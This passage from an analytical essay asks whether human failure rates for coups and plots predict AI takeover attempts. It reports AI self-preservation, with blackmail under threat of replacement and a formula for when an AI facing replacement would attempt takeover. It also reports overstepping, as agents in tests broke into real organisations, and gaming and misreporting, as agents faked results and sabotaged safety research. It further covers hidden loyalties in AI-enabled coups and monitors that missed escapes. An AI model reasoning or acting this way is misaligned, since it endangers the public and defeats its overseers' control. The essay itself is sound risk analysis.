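Those figures are probably too high, given how the chemical ratings compare with real outcomes. But the same calculation can be used to choose a threshold. If people would tolerate one mass-casualty biological attack a century and expected ten attempts a year, the highest acceptable success rate would be 0.1%, one-fortieth of the 4% threshold. Experts reading a written plan probably could not tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance.

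## Do human failure rates apply to AI systems?

The success rates for conquests, coups and weapons plots come from human attempts, and people often fail for reasons that might not affect an AI. Alvarado failed at Quito partly because almost all his men went over to his rivals, which copies of a single AI system might have no reason to do. But AI systems also fail in ways that people seldom do, so human success rates could be too low or too high for AI.

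### Which causes of failure carry over

An AI might avoid hunger, cold and exhaustion as well as desertion. Most of Ayllón's 600 settlers died within months of landing. Software doesn't tire or starve, though it needs computers and electricity that somebody has to pay for.

An AI might also have no fear of prison or death. Some of the 32 abandoned weapons plots in Binder's database may have ended because the plotters lost their nerve, and an AI in their place might have carried on. That wouldn't necessarily raise its success rate, because the AI might also act on worse odds, making more attempts and failing in a larger share of them.

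Alert defenders, bad luck and missing information would affect an AI too. Melo lost to a Chinese fleet armed with copied guns. Castro did not know at first that the Gujaratis' retreat was a trap, and better planning can't supply facts that a defender has hidden.

Some weaknesses may be worse in an AI than in human criminals, who usually know whether their target exists and can buy a phone. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number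 to register an email address, but could not find a way to pay for one.

An AI also depends on computers that other people control. Unless it has copied itself elsewhere, its operators can stop every copy at once.

If an AI would avoid one cause of human failure, its estimated success rate shouldn't rise by the full share of attempts that failed that way, because some of those attempts would have failed for other reasons. Suppose that of 100 human attempts, 40 collapse because allies desert, 50 keep their allies but lose to defenders or bad luck, and 10 succeed. Of the 60 attempts that kept their allies, 10 succeeded, so the best estimate for an AI that couldn't lose its allies is about 17%, not the 50% we would get by counting all 40 desertions as successes. This assumes that those 40 attempts would have succeeded at the same rate as the other 60. If the AI also ruined 30% of its attempts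 by misreading its situation, the estimate would fall to about 12%, close to the human rate of 10%.

### Fifty attempts at 2% each

A failed coup plotter often ends up dead or in prison, and even Pizarro made only three attempts on Peru. An AI could make many more by running copies of itself. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the results are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

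1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 50 copies of an AI system make independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. But if all 50 use the same plan and one flaw would ruin it, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays near 2%.

Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. In each row of the table, the average attempt has a 2% chance of success, but the plan can work only in some situations.

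| Share of situations in which the plan can work | Chance per attempt in those situations | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 64% |
| 50% | 4% | 44% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 4% | 50% | 4% |
| 2% | 100% | 2% |

The expected number of successes is one in every row, so for crimes whose damage adds up, such as ransomware, the average yearly harm is the same whether or not the copies fail together. A takeover only has to succeed once, so independent attempts are much more dangerous than attempts that fail together.

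Tests suggest that failures among copies of a model are far from independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a benchmark of retail tasks on which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and had a 25% chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts at a task. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would be about 2%, so the model must have succeeded reliably on some tasks and failed reliably on others.

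Copies of a model also make similar mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.906 between the errors in two answers from the same model. Averaging 30 such answers reduced error only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones would. The correlation between different models was 0.591, so mixing models helps but doesn't make the answers independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by the same model tended to fail on the same inputs.

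It is less clear whether this problem grows as models improve. The study of software found that stronger models had more distinct failures, while *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so both findings may be right.

Something similar happened in the Anthropic incidents, where four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong company. But an attacker could give each copy different instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring whether repeated runs take similar routes, as well as whether they end the same way. Runs that take different routes are less likely to meet the same obstacle.

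Each failure can also change the odds of the next attempt. If the attacker learned enough to double its chance after every failure, five attempts starting at 2% would give a 51% chance of success. If the defenders learned enough to halve the attacker's chance each time, the overall chance of success would stay below 4% however many attempts followed. If the chance stayed at 2% but each failure had a 10% chance of getting the system discovered and shut down for good, the chance of ever succeeding would be about 17%, even with no limit on attempts.

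An attacker can learn from a failure only if it can tell what went wrong and pass that on. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and Parmar, 2026) tested whether six leading models could find the mistakes in records of AI agents at work. The best model correctly identified the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs. However, agents in an AISI test in July 2026 left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

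Defenders also learn. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Another new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, did less well when Anthropic tried it on the old incidents. It missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

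### AI in place of a coup's supporters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove a plotter's need for human supporters. Today even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems and robots could do their jobs, a leader could replace them with machines that obey one person.

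The most worrying case is an army of autonomous weapons. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that the weapons follow their orders, and a military crisis could rush the weapons into service before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders. The head of an AI company could instead build a hidden loyalty into its systems and have each generation pass it on to the next, including systems the army later bought. A few people with exclusive access to the best AI could also use it to plan strategy, hack military systems or develop weapons, with no human staff to report them.

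Davidson argues in episode 46 of the AXRP podcast that a tenth of an army can win a coup, even if most of the rest would prefer the old government. He draws on Naunihal Singh's account of coups, in which soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won, and if nobody objects, other soldiers start to believe it. Davidson thinks secret control of 10% of military AI systems could also be enough, provided the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

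If this is right, past coups are a weaker guide to future ones. Elite officers have succeeded far more often than combat officers, presumably in part because they could get more people to obey them. Machines that obey regardless of rank could narrow that gap. About a quarter of the plots on the Cline Center's list ended before the plotters acted, and a plot with fewer human members has fewer people who might give it away. AI could also lead to attempts in established democracies, where coups are rare because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

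The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy. The routes that rely on open or hidden loyalty also require governments or armies to have deployed it. Until then, a plotter still needs officers, and past failure rates remain somewhat informative. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect the plotters to be heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI projects, so their argument gives little reason to think that a small group of outsiders with a commercial chatbot would do as well as a defence minister.

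Another objection is that the plotters' opponents may have AI too. Davidson and his co-authors accept that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, but they expect rising costs, faster progress and government centralisation to concentrate access in fewer hands. If several rivals kept pace with one another, this part of the argument would be much weaker.

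Replacing people with AI removes human failures but introduces AI failures. Soldiers may desert a few at a time, but an army that runs on one model could refuse or misread an order all at once. In Davidson's scenario, the 10% would fail if the other 90% resisted instead of standing aside. Governments can influence whether the 90% resist through how they design the systems and how many suppliers they use.

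Nobody can yet check the argument against a record of attempts. Its fullest scenario follows an invented project leader who builds hidden loyalties into the army's robots, surrounds the White House and declares himself head of state. Like the catastrophe stories proposed in *Dark Speculation*, the scenario describes a plot that succeeds. The argument gives good reason to distrust past success rates for a heavily automated state, but it doesn't provide other rates to use instead.

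### When would an AI attempt a takeover?

An AI pursuing its own goals would also have to choose to make an attempt. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists what this requires. The AI must make and carry out plans, and consider plans that involve seizing power. It must care about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. It must also judge seizing power to be better, by its own standards, than the best alternative.

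Carlsmith thinks people often neglect the last condition, and illustrates it with an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has roughly even odds of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how happy she is with her current life, how much she would want the money if she had to live on the run, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she wants to avoid getting caught.

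These factors fit into a version of the earlier formula for coup plotters. If success is worth V after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes about the route, failure costs F, and carrying on as normal is worth S, an attempt is worthwhile when

p > (S + F) / (V + F)

When success is worth 100 (V), carrying on is worth 30 (S) and failure loses 50 (F), the AI should act only if its chance of success is above 53%. If it expects its developers to replace it tomorrow, carrying on might be worth only 1, and failure might lose only 1 because the AI has little left. It should then act at any chance above about 2%.

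A patient AI can also wait for better odds. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success now and expects a 60% chance in a year. If there is a 20% chance that its developers will replace or retrain it first, waiting gives it a 48% chance of success. If that risk is 95%, waiting gives it only a 3% chance, so acting now is better.

A patient AI system might make no attempts for years and then make one with good odds of success, so the absence of earlier attempts would be weak evidence of safety. Desperate systems would leave a series of failures, but we could infer little from them about the prospects of a later, more capable system that had waited.

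Even an AI facing replacement has options other than attempting a takeover. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned systems that hide their goals, have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and expect more capable successors to make them obsolete. In its opening scenario, such a system quietly sabotages safety research but never attempts a takeover, because it finds no opportunity worth the risk of getting caught. It might also try to give its successor the same goals, or accept payment from people for revealing its misalignment. An offer of payment raises S in the formula, so the AI would need better odds before it acted.

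There is some evidence that the threat of replacement affects how models behave. The Jerusalem Post described tests in 2025 in which Claude Opus 4, acting in a simulated company, attempted blackmail or other misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios, most often when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. But blackmailing an executive is a much smaller step than seizing power, and the 96% measures how often the model tried, not how often it would have succeeded.

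Carlsmith's analysis also assumes that the AI's choice is broadly rational. Mythos 5 repeatedly interpreted signs of the real internet as part of a simulation, and an AI that misjudged its odds as badly might attempt a takeover far too early. Human failure rates would be irrelevant to an AI that could take over easily by many different routes, because it would hardly need to consider failure. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover mostly assume this situation.

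### Records of AI attempts

AI records that include failures also come from outside cyber ranges. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 tests of hacking ability with internet access on and the developers' safeguards off. In 10 of these tests, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), these attempts were unsuccessful and caused no known harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

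With no successes in 19 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 15%. But actions in the same run are unlikely to be independent. Counting each of the 10 runs as one attempt gives a more cautious bound of 26%.

The 8% share of runs with unsanctioned actions is also misleading, because it averages over models that behaved very differently. According to Scientific American, AISI tested seven models, and 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with such actions, and the other five models took none. If each model had about the same number of runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in roughly half of its own.

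Anthropic searched a much larger set of records, scanning about 481 million transcripts and having Claude review 9.2 million of them. It found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious. Seven in 481 million is not a useful success rate, because most of those transcripts gave the model no reason or opportunity to attack anyone. The incidents are also selected on the outcome, since Claude got in in all four. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident, so even a company with its own logs can overlook cases.

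The transcripts are more useful for showing what happened within a run. Mythos 5 failed to pay for a phone number, found a free email service instead, and published three versions of a malicious software package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. A record of only the result would show one success in one attempt and omit the failures along the way.

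Anthropic could also rerun the same situation, which nobody can do with a coup. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised its target was real. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been lucky. In a rebuilt version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

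These percentages measure how often a model makes an attempt when it has the chance. The human record can't supply that figure because it leaves out people who had the chance but didn't try. However, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real situations. In its simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The fall from 80% to 30% also shows how quickly a rate for one model can go out of date.

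Collections of reported cases are less useful. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, documented nearly 700 cases of AI agents acting against users' orders between October 2025 and March 2026, according to TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*. Reports increased fivefold over that period. Without a count of all the agents' tasks, nobody can tell whether agents disobeyed at a higher rate or people used them more.

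Even a complete record of successes and failures can omit harm. Rahman and colleagues classified 6,967 mistakes in 2,518 runs and found that agents sometimes deleted data, corrupted systems or faked their results in runs that counted as solved.

For now, AI systems' track records can best replace human ones for the technical stages of hacking, where AI systems have completed whole attacks on simulated networks. Human track records are still needed for stages that depend on other people. In the ransomware model by Murray and colleagues, for example, an AI that completed every technical stage would raise the gang's chance of getting paid from 1.9% to 30%. To raise it further, the AI would also have to change how victims respond.
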